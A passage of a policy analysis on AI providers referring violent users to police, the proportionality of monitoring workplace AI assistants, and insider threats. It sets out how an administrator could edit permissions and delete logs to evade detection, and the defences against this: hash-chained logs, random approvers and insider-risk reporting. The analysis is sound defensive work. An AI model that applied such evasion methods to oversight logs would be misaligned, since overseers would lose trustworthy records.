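Some people would reject this arithmetic because they think a company shouldn't expose a thousand innocent people to the police to catch one guilty person, whatever the totals. Those who accept it still have to compare a referral with the provider's next-best option. Waiting may be reasonable if that option is to keep the account open with fewer capabilities and review it every day, but the case for a referral is stronger if the option is a ban and no further contact.

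### What the referral counts leave out

From July to September 2026, OpenAI sent the authorities more than 200 referrals about possible violence, or a little over two a day. That is about one for every five million users, if the service has a billion. The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it didn't say which countries received them, how many concerned specific victims, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the people it referred turned out to be harmless, which outsiders would need to know to judge its threshold for referral.

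One of the two news reports OpenAI linked to as support shows how hard it can be to tell a success from a mistake. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. He may have been about to kill his son, or he may have been locked up over something he would never have done. Providers should send both sides of the conversation, because a reply can change what a message means, for example if the chatbot suggested the scenario.

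OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country. Its existing page of figures, *Trust & transparency*, covers requests from governments and reports of child sexual exploitation. Governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, far fewer than the number of times OpenAI now approaches the authorities about violence.

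In the same six months, the company sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse. Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the center and publishes a count. These reports far outnumber violence referrals, partly because US law requires them and partly because an abusive image is usually illegal in itself. A message about violence seldom is, so a reviewer has to predict what its author will do. The number of child-safety reports is therefore no reason to expect, or want, as many violence referrals.

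### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

A key precedent for the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is a California case about a psychologist. In 1969, a patient at a University of California hospital told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could have worked out who she was. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

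In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists who determine, or should determine by the standards of their profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a comparable duty, since ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for the shooter and some other users, McIntyre reports. The argument needs five premises:

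1. People normally have no legal duty to protect strangers from somebody else, but a special relationship with the dangerous person can create one.
2. OpenAI had such a relationship with the shooter.
3. OpenAI knew, or should have known, that she posed a serious danger to others.
4. Reasonable care required it to tell the police.
5. Telling the police would probably have prevented the deaths.

The first is settled law in California. OpenAI disputes the second, pointing out that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It is right that nobody at the company examined the shooter, took a history or promised to treat her. Therapists also have professional standards for judging danger, and none exist yet for judging it from a chat log. But the court in Tarasoff relied on the therapist's knowledge of the danger and the public's interest in safety, as well as on the license. OpenAI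 had a written record, which most therapists don't, and staff whose job was to assess it. However, if confiding in a chatbot were enough to create the relationship, the duty would cover millions of users and might extend to companies that run diary apps or online games.

Whether OpenAI knew of a serious danger is mainly a question of fact. The patient in *Tarasoff* told a professional who had met him that he intended to kill a particular woman. Chat messages may be fiction, fantasy or dark jokes, and a provider often can't tell whether they are. Four years after *Tarasoff*, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighborhood, because there was no identifiable victim. The chat logs may show whether the shooter mentioned her school or anyone in it. If two reviewers concluded that she threatened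 real people, as the plaintiffs allege, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the evidence was too weak.

Telling the police can fail to prevent an attack, as it did in Tarasoff, where the police met the patient and released him. Warning an intended victim gives her a chance to protect herself, but a provider that sees a vague threat against a school can warn only the authorities. A broad duty to report also harms people who are wrongly reported, as may have happened to the Brazilian farmer. If companies are liable for failing to report attacks but not for reporting harmless people, they will report doubtful cases to be safe.

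The plaintiffs also have to show that a call in June 2025 would have made a difference the following February. OpenAI argues that police, mental health providers and school officials in British Columbia have much of the evidence on causation, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A visit from the RCMP might have led to treatment or the removal of guns, or the officers might have found an unhappy teenager who said she was joking.

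Another objection is that a duty to warn could increase deaths overall if people stop confiding. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states as they adopted different rules for therapists and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients hid violent thoughts or therapists avoided violent patients. But the estimate seems large, given how few killers are likely to be in therapy at the time, and homicide rates change for many reasons. It is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure what would happen with chatbots, where some users already assume that the company can read everything and others would lose the only place they can confide.

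A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. The law would require a provider to make a referral when its own trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible threat to real people. The provider wouldn't have to predict violence from ambiguous text or search every conversation. But the duty would give companies a reason to hire fewer reviewers or to discourage them from writing down their conclusions, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard of review and require a written reason whenever a manager overrules a reviewer.

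### Law and proposals in the United States and Canada

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but has no general equivalent for threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain providers can disclose messages, but lets them tell the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. In the December ruling on the chat logs, the judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reports. That ruling concerned secrecy in court and may not settle whether the Act applies. But the Act would not have prevented OpenAI from reporting an emergency in either case, because it either doesn't apply or allows such reports.

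State law is somewhat more specific. California has narrowed the Tarasoff duty by statute, so that psychotherapists are liable only when a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Its 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services but not a report to the police. According to Bond, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticizes letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

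Canadian privacy law also permits a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada identified three factors for deciding when public safety can override the confidentiality of a client's communications with a lawyer: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a risk of serious injury or death, and imminent danger. OpenAI's old threshold resembles this test. But permission to disclose does not create a duty to do so. Lee, a lawyer, explains in the commentary *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that Canadian law can require someone who creates or controls a danger to warn those at risk, but that no Canadian court has decided whether this applies to an AI company.

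The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, including by having crisis intervention protocols for cases such as self-harm and suicide, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked for consistent national standards with clear reporting thresholds. Ujjal Dosanjh, a former B.C. attorney general, wants the province to pass its own law requiring companies to report such threats to the police. Lee says the province could do this in a single session.

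Others are wary of mandatory reporting. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for requiring companies to disclose more about their practices instead. Transparency would help researchers and lawmakers see the effects of a threshold, but it would not by itself connect a particular user with someone who can help.

The wording of any reporting law will matter as much as whether there is one. If it requires companies to report only "imminent" threats, a company in OpenAI's position in June 2025 could still argue that it had nothing to report. If it requires them to report any discussion of violence, the police will also receive reports about novelists. A workable rule would have to specify how much evidence of planning requires a report when there is no date for an attack, who receives the report, how much of the conversation it includes, and what happens to it after the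 police find that the person is harmless.

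## How much monitoring is justified

An operator can respond to misuse only after someone notices it, and noticing it usually requires monitoring many people who have done nothing wrong. Courts in Europe and elsewhere judge such monitoring by a sequence of tests called proportionality, which a security team can also use as a checklist.

### Four tests, in order

Suppose the battery manufacturer wants to store everything its 10,000 employees type to the AI assistant and have security staff read the conversations of 100 randomly chosen employees.

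1. Legitimate aim: is the company entitled to pursue this purpose? Protecting trade secrets qualifies. Finding out who is organizing a union doesn't.
2. Suitability: would the monitoring help? Choosing 100 people at random would almost certainly miss both of the company's misusers, so this plan barely helps.
3. Necessity: would something less intrusive work about as well? Counting the files each person opens would probably catch more bulk copying, and nobody would have to read a conversation.
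4. Balance: is the remaining benefit worth what it costs the people monitored?

The order of the tests matters because an operator can always describe a terrible harm. If the method doesn't help prevent that harm, it fails the second test, no matter how terrible the harm is. In practice, most disagreements are about the third test, because a less intrusive method usually catches somewhat fewer people, and somebody has to decide whether it still works "about as well".

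### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The leading case on employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. A private company had banned personal use of its computers, and Mr. Bărbulescu had signed a copy of the rule. In July 2007 the company asked him to explain his internet use, and he said he had used his Yahoo Messenger account only for work. Fifty minutes later the company showed him a 45-page transcript of his messages, including ones to his brother and fiancée. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

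In 2016, a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to one, that his right to private life had not been violated. In September 2017, the Grand Chamber disagreed by eleven votes to six, finding that Romania had violated that right because its courts had failed to consider the relevant questions (European Court of Human Rights, 2017). The judgment lists six factors that national courts should consider.

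| Factor | What happened in the Romanian case | The same question about an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | He knew of the ban on personal use, but apparently not that the company might read his messages | Do employees know that the company stores their prompts, and who may read them? |
| Extent | The company recorded all his messages in real time, and the courts never examined this | Does it store every conversation? For how long, and for how many readers? |
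| Reasons | A court mentioned trade secrets, legal liability and damage to IT systems, but nobody suggested he had caused any such risk | What justifies reading the text instead of counting files? |
| Less intrusive methods | The courts did not look into them sufficiently | Would access logs be enough? |
| Consequences | He lost his job, and the courts did not weigh this | Does an alert lead to a question or to a dismissal? |
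| Safeguards | The courts never established whether the company had read the messages before asking him to explain | Who has to approve opening a conversation? |

The court added that a monitored employee must be able to ask a judge whether the employer respected these criteria.

An employer that has only banned personal use of its AI assistant has therefore not given notice that it reads the conversations. The third factor is harder to apply. If an employer had to show that a particular employee had already endangered its secrets, it could hardly screen for insider threats at all. But the court said that reading content needs a stronger justification than monitoring the flow of messages. A sensible reading is that a general risk can justify general measures, such as access logs, while reading one person's conversations requires a reason specific to that person.

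### The rules that apply now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covers most workplace monitoring. Employers need a legal basis and usually rely on their legitimate interests, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse consent. They may collect only the data the purpose requires, and they must usually write an impact assessment before monitoring staff systematically. The regulation also generally forbids significant decisions made by software alone, so the manufacturer could not dismiss the engineer just because a detector flagged her.

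Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The software Shaw describes looks for anger in employees' messages, so it seems to fall outside the ban.

The Act also treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk, which would probably include a detector that scores employees. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). From then on, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign trained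 people to oversee it.

No general U.S. federal law requires private employers to keep their monitoring proportionate. The Stored Communications Act, reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, prohibits breaking into stored messages but exempts access authorized by the service's provider. An employer that runs its own message system can therefore generally read the messages stored on it. New York and a few other states require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.

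Government employers also have to respect the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police department read two months of an officer's pager messages to find out whether its monthly limit was too low for the work. The Supreme Court held that the search was reasonable, partly because the department left out messages he sent off duty.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Act generally bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages to outsiders, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies. Congress wrote those service categories in 1986, and lawyers disagree about whether chatbots fit them. Stanford CIS (2026) describes Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell's argument that a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even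 when no other person receives it. Panelists quoted in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought that the Act probably covers many chatbots, though the Tumbler Ridge judge was not convinced that it covers ChatGPT.

If the Act applies, a provider could give the manufacturer the conversations on the manufacturer's own account, with its consent. The provider could not hand over an employee's personal conversations merely because the employer asked. Either way, the Act does little to limit what the provider itself reads. Most of those limits come from the provider's contracts and from privacy law.

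### Employees can bargain, customers can leave

An employer can tell staff how it will monitor them before the monitoring begins, and a union or works council can negotiate over it. In Germany, works councils have a legal right to take part in decisions about technology that monitors employees. Representatives can ask questions that individual employees may be afraid to ask, such as whether the security team may pass an employee's conversation with the AI system to that employee's manager.

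Customers of a public chatbot have nobody to negotiate for them. They accept terms that few people read and that the provider can change. They can leave more easily than an employee can resign, but they tell a chatbot about illnesses, marriages and debts, which the manufacturer's engineers have little reason to discuss with a work assistant. Ticking a box is weak evidence that they considered any of this. A provider that can't rely on meaningful consent should compensate with outside audits, published error rates and a real way to appeal.

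A bank's customers who use its chatbot are in between, because they know the bank but may not know which AI vendor handles their words. California's wiretap law forbids third parties from learning the contents of a communication in transit without consent. Plaintiffs argue that a chatbot vendor can be such a third party, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and courts disagree about how to decide whether it is. A vendor that analyzes conversations for its own purposes is probably more exposed to these claims than one that only passes the conversations on, so it should make sure the bank's notice mentions any screening for misuse.

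### What monitoring does to the people monitored

Monitoring could also make people behave worse. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is the most useful summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of 70 samples from 63 studies. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
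|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behavior includes deliberately working slowly, wasting the employer's resources or humiliating a coworker. A correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and such behavior is small. If half of a workforce were monitored, about 54.5% of the monitored employees would be in the half of the workforce that behaved worse, compared with 45.5% of the others.

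Only one of the 11 samples on counterproductive behavior came from a laboratory, so it is unclear whether monitoring causes bad behavior or employers monitor more where staff already behave badly. Most of the research also took place in call centers or laboratories and concerned performance tracking, such as counting calls or keystrokes. Monitoring seems to harm well-being more when the system gives workers feedback on their performance. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback, and there was no clear relationship without it. This comparison is based on few samples, but it suggests that a security log that nobody uses to rate people's work would be less stressful.

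Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. This supports telling workers that they are monitored, for practical as well as legal reasons.

Experiments on whether monitoring reduces misconduct have had mixed results. Jean (2022), in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, describes a study by Chase Thiel, a business professor, who gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who had been told they would be electronically monitored were more likely to cheat. Thiel's explanation is that monitoring takes away people's own motivation to behave well.

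But in a study of 768 telemarketing employees, cheating increased when the company made its checking look laxer than it was, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. The callers earned bonuses for pledges, and managers phoned some of the donors to check. *Cleaning House* followed 392 restaurants in five companies as they adopted software that detects theft by staff, and compared changes at restaurants that adopted it at different times. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior, not because the companies replaced them.

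Differences in what employers monitored may explain why these results conflict. The restaurants and the telemarketer checked for a specific kind of dishonesty, and staff could see that it would have consequences for them. Security logging is more like these checks than like counting keystrokes. It is even more like the case of the hospital that warned employees about opening patients' records, where the warned employees reoffended far less often. However, none of these studies tested AI logs, and an employer that also used its security logs to find slow workers would probably get results more like those from call centers.

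People may also stop asking harmless questions. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) examined Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and 40 other countries. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as sensitive both personally and to the government.

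Neither study was an experiment, and other events in 2013 could explain part of the decline. Both studies also concern secret government surveillance, which may frighten people more than an employer's announced monitoring policy. But a nurse who thinks the hospital reads her prompts may still not ask the assistant whether a colleague's dosing error has to be reported. The hospital would have no record of the questions that monitoring deterred, so it would probably underestimate this effect.

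### Better treatment as a security measure

Researchers at CERT have proposed reducing the number of people who want to do harm. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues studied perceived organizational support, or how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Fair pay, flexible hours and considerate supervisors tend to raise it.

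Researchers first rated three cases of disgruntled insiders. All three insiders felt unsupported by their organization, but only two were disengaged from their work. The researchers then surveyed people who run insider threat programs. Respondents who thought their organization's employees felt better supported also reported less cyber theft and sabotage there.

This evidence is weak. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) reports that 23 of about 90 organizations answered the survey. One person in each organization estimated both how supported the staff felt and how often they misbehaved, so gloomy respondents would be enough to produce the correlation. Frequent misbehavior might also lead managers to treat everyone with more suspicion. Moore and colleagues warn that the result doesn't generalize to other organizations. However,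 a later article that draws on the survey, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, calls the accumulated evidence sufficient to include such practices in guidance for insider risk programs.

Some benefit is still plausible, because most of the saboteurs in the older studies held a grievance about work. But many of the fraudsters did not, and the battery engineer may like her employer. Unlike detectors, this approach harms nobody through false alarms, because, as the CERT Division points out, an employer doesn't have to find out who is unhappy before it treats people better. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* suggests pairing monitoring with more control over one's own work, and penalties with a confidential way to complain. An AI provider can do little of this for its customers, and the Cambodian scammers were not acting on a grievance against OpenAI.

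### Designs that expose less

A company can find much of the same misuse while learning less about its staff, mainly by checking the least revealing records first. For the manufacturer, these are records of which files the assistant opened, how many, and where it sent them. The company can use them to detect bulk copying without reading anyone's conversations. They don't help when the harm is in the writing itself, as when an employee uses the assistant to draft threatening letters.

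Software can then screen the conversations connected with unusual access, so that a person reads only the excerpts that still look suspicious. Automated screening is still monitoring, because it can be wrong and the company can change what it searches for. But if the software discards what it doesn't flag, colleagues won't see personal details in that material, such as a mention of a divorce.

Deleting records quickly limits what a thief, a curious administrator or someone with a court order can later obtain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* discusses whether the Fourth Amendment protects data that customers share with an AI company. The question is unsettled, so the government may be able to demand a provider's stored conversations. But deleting records too early makes gradual theft harder to detect. The engineer took about 40 files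 over three weeks, and a seven-day log would hold only about 13 of them at a time. The manufacturer could keep the conversation text for a week and the daily file counts for three months. From December 2027, employers in the EU will have to keep a high-risk detector's logs for at least six months, which is a good reason to leave conversation text out of them.

Analysts seldom need a name at first. The system can replace names with codes, and a separate office, such as the data protection officer's, can keep the list that matches codes to people. An analyst then sees that user 4417 opened forty files and is due to leave within a month. To learn the user's name, the analyst writes down a reason and a second person approves it. The system records each request, and an auditor later checks a sample, including requests that identified people who turned out to be harmless. Codes give little protection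 in small teams, where "a cell designer who leaves in May" may describe only one person.

The company should tell employees what it records, who can read the records, how long it keeps them and what may happen as a result. It doesn't have to reveal the exact thresholds. An appeal should go to someone other than the original reviewer. The employee should see the evidence unless that would endanger somebody or ruin an ongoing investigation.

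### When the provider keeps nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider can't look back at earlier exchanges when a later one seems suspicious, so only the customer can do that part of the monitoring.

Employees don't always gain privacy when the provider doesn't store their conversations. If the manufacturer stores them instead, they are held by the company that decides on promotions. An engineer who asked the assistant about parental leave or reporting a safety defect might prefer that the provider held them. If neither company keeps the conversations, an employee wrongly flagged by a detector can't show what she actually asked.

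The contract should therefore name who stores the text, who reviews alerts, how quickly they do so, and what the provider is told. The manufacturer might store conversations for 30 days under its own encryption key and handle suspected theft itself. The provider would receive a signal only for dangers such as biological weapons, and could suspend access if the manufacturer didn't respond within a day. A small firm with no security staff could not meet those terms. Its provider could reasonably let it choose between accepting some data retention and using a less dangerous model.

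### Three designs for one company

The manufacturer could monitor its assistant in three ways. The first is to use file logs alone. The second is staged review, in which the file logs flag 3% of harmless staff and 70% of misusers, software screens those people's conversations, and a person reads excerpts from the ones that remain. The third is to scan every conversation and have a person read the recent history of everyone flagged.

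Suppose two of the 10,000 employees misuse the assistant each year, each would cause $1 million of harm, and catching one prevents half of that harm. In the staged design, the software passes on 85% of the misusers and 10% of the harmless people who reach it.

| | File logs | Staged review | Full scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misusers caught | 40% | 59.5% | 80% |
| Expected harm prevented per year | $400,000 | $595,000 | $800,000 |
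| Harmless people reviewed | 50 | 30 | 200 |
| Employees whose conversations software screens | None | About 300 | 10,000 |
| Harmless people's messages that a person reads | None | 600 | 100,000 |

The full scan prevents the most harm but also intrudes the most, so to compare the designs we have to put a price on intrusion. If each wrongful review costs $1,000 in time and distress, and each message a stranger reads costs another $1, staged review has the highest net benefit at about $564,000, followed by the full scan at $500,000 and file logs at $350,000.

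Nobody has measured these inputs, and small changes reverse the ranking:

- If the file logs flagged 60% of misusers instead of 70%, staged review would fall to about $479,000, behind the full scan.
- If each misuser would cause more than about $1.3 million of harm, the full scan would also win.
- If there were one misuser every five years, only staged review would be worth having, with a net benefit of about $29,000 a year.
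- If employees used the assistant less because software might read their conversations, and this cost the company more than about $21 per person a year, file logs would beat both other designs.
- If the full scan made one more employee resentful enough to become a misuser each year, it would be worse than no monitoring at all, by about $100,000.

The last possibility is the hardest to rule out. A study would need far more than 10,000 people to detect one additional misuser in 10,000, and existing studies of monitored workers are much smaller. The manufacturer can measure the other inputs more easily. It can test its detector with volunteers and check whether staff use the assistant less after monitoring is announced.

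### When one misuser could kill millions

The case for monitoring is stronger if a user could cause a pandemic. Suppose that screening every conversation about biology lowered the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 100,000. That would save an average of 100 lives a year. If the screening also meant that strangers read some conversations of a thousand honest scientists, most people would probably still accept it, and most of the scientists might too.

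The case for monitoring depends on more than large numbers. An employer can improve its detector after missing one thief, but a society may not get that chance after a pandemic. It would be unreasonable to demand, as the court did in *Bărbulescu*, that the risk be more than theoretical in the individual case. A patient misuser can also divide the work among many innocent-looking sessions, so the provider has to keep some history. Monitoring may also be less intrusive than the alternative, which is to refuse these capabilities to nearly everyone, including vaccine developers.

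The reply is that a large enough harm can justify anything if nothing constrains the other numbers. If the reduction were one in ten billion, the same screening would save an average of 0.001 lives a year, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Providers can at least test suitability by having experts attempt forbidden projects through ordinary accounts and publishing how many attempts the screening catches. If serious misusers move to open-weight models, the screening will mostly examine honest people.

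Monitoring systems built to prevent serious harm also get used for other purposes. Police forces bought license plate cameras to solve crimes, and some officers used them to track former girlfriends. A provider that stores biology conversations to prevent a pandemic will get requests for them from lawyers in patent disputes and from governments that want to know what foreign laboratories are doing.

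These objections narrow the case for broader monitoring to automated screening of everyone for a short list of catastrophic harms, with a person reading only what the software flags and a binding rule against using the results for anything else. For example, the battery manufacturer can't justify reading its engineers' conversations about suppliers by pointing to the possibility of a pandemic.

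## Users who control the monitoring

The battery manufacturer's monitoring works only if the people who run it are honest. An alert about the engineer goes to an analyst, who gets a second person's approval to learn the engineer's name and then tells her manager. If the head of security is stealing cell designs, he receives the alert about himself. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because he could dismiss its alerts or change the rule that produces them.

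Administrators, some employees of AI developers, and the leaders of companies and governments have this kind of control over an AI system.

| | Administrator | AI developer's employee | Executive or official |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person controls | Permissions, logs and alerts | Unreleased models, or models without safety filters | The rules, the budget and other people's jobs |
| How misuse may look in the records | Routine maintenance, or nothing at all | Ordinary research | Authorized work |
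| Who could stop it | Someone who holds a separate copy of the records | A security team that doesn't answer to the research staff | Staff who refuse, a board, a court or a legislature |

### Administrators who can edit the record

Suppose the administrator of the manufacturer's AI assistant wants the complete cell designs. On Friday evening he adds himself to the 200 people who can export them, has an agent copy the files, removes himself from the group and deletes the log entries. On Monday the permissions look the same as before, and the detector has no record of the export to score. Public cases of administrators tampering with an AI system's logs are hard to find, but successful ones would not appear in the public record.

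An administrator can also misuse the logs by reading them. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that Microsoft copies employees' Copilot prompts and the answers into a hidden mailbox folder that compliance staff can search. Someone with that permission could search for his own name and learn which colleague has been asking Copilot how to file a complaint about him.

In the nearest real case, the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on some of the charges. The dissidents couldn't see who had opened their records, so they depended on Twitter to notice.

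A company can make its logs much harder to alter by chaining the entries together. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one letter of the text changes. Each new fingerprint also covers the previous one:

fingerprint n = H(fingerprint n−1, record n)

If the administrator deletes record 500, fingerprint 500 and every later one stop matching. He could recalculate them all, so every few minutes the company has to send the latest fingerprint to somebody he doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. The auditor can then show that somebody later changed Friday's log, without ever receiving the conversations.

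The administrator can still edit a record before the next fingerprint goes out, or turn off logging before misusing the system and claim it was for maintenance. A fingerprint can prove that a record has changed but can't restore it, so the company also needs a second copy of the log, which someone could misuse too. Auditors also have to compare the fingerprints to detect tampering.

Requiring a second person to approve changes to permissions helps too, but how much depends on who chooses that person. Suppose 20 colleagues can approve a change, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help with a theft. If the software picks the approver at random, the administrator has a 0.1% chance of getting a willing one. If he picks, and knows his colleagues well enough to tell who is willing, his chance rises to about 2%, the probability that at least one of the 20 is willing. An executive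 who sets the approver's salary probably has a higher chance than that.

### Staff of AI developers

Developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During those weeks, an employee with access who wanted help with a cyberattack would have had a tool the public couldn't get, and their job might have made their questions look like legitimate work.

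Laws in California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but leave them a lot of discretion about what to report. Delaney and colleagues propose a standard under which a developer would submit a full update within 14 days if something had significantly undermined its previous case for safety, and would otherwise report every three months. For insider threats, the developer would have to provide evidence on three questions.

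- Means: how much would the model add to what an insider could already do? The evidence includes experiments that compare internal models with public ones on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and tests of whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorized staff.
- Motive: is anyone inclined to do harm? The developer would describe its background checks, report security violations whether or not they were malicious, and give the number of people it had flagged, as far as employment and privacy law allow.
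- Opportunity: could an insider do it unnoticed? The developer would count the people who can query each model, retrain it or reach its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It would also count those with access to helpful-only versions, and describe its logging and the results of simulated insider attacks.

Most of this would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use a description of the monitoring to evade it. Delaney and colleagues compare the annex to penetration testing reports, which companies rarely publish, for the same reason. The comparison is fair for detection methods and vetting criteria but weaker for counts. Publishing that 40 people can use a helpful-only model would barely help a thief, and it would let outsiders ask questions if the number rose to 400 within a year.

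The proposal treats a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, provided that vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong. But a company that does little monitoring will also flag few employees. The number would be stronger evidence if the company also reported what share of volunteers posing as thieves its own monitoring had caught. Even good monitoring may not be enough against a spy with a government's help. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it had not achieved the level of security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders.

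They also leave out harm that insiders do without using an internal model, which is much of what prosecutors have alleged so far. In 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, for copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. He didn't need an unreleased model to do that, and neither did the person who hid a recorder at OpenAI.

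### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device behind a television in a conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, of planting it. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to begin on January 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

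Court papers described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) allege that Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) places these questions between August 17 and September 16. From September 24 to 30, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to send prompts about building an audio recorder, encrypting its memory card and listening to it live. The complaint does not charge her.

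If the allegations are true, monitoring each account separately would have revealed very little. OpenAI could log the questions about rooms, but anyone arranging a meeting might ask them. The questions about recorders were more revealing, but they came from an account in someone else's name, and even those might have looked like an electronics project to a reviewer who didn't know about the conference room. Gioino reports that it was unclear whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it wasn't, no single company had both sets of questions. OpenAI had not told her whether any of the prompts had raised an alert before staff found the device.

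Investigators connected the wife's account to Alfozan's because hers referred to his and the two shared identifiers and internet addresses. That is much easier with a suspect in mind. To make the connection in advance, an AI company would have to match its customers' accounts to its employees' households, which means monitoring spouses and children who never agreed to it. This would be hard to justify as necessary without a specific reason to suspect someone. A shared internet address also can't prove who typed a prompt. Bot Mutiny reports that one of Alfozan's lawyers told the BBC the defense would investigate "who was responsible".

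The chatbot prompts may also have come too late to serve as a warning. Prosecutors say Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). If so, some were made before the first prompt. The defense says the government has found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. On November 24 a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

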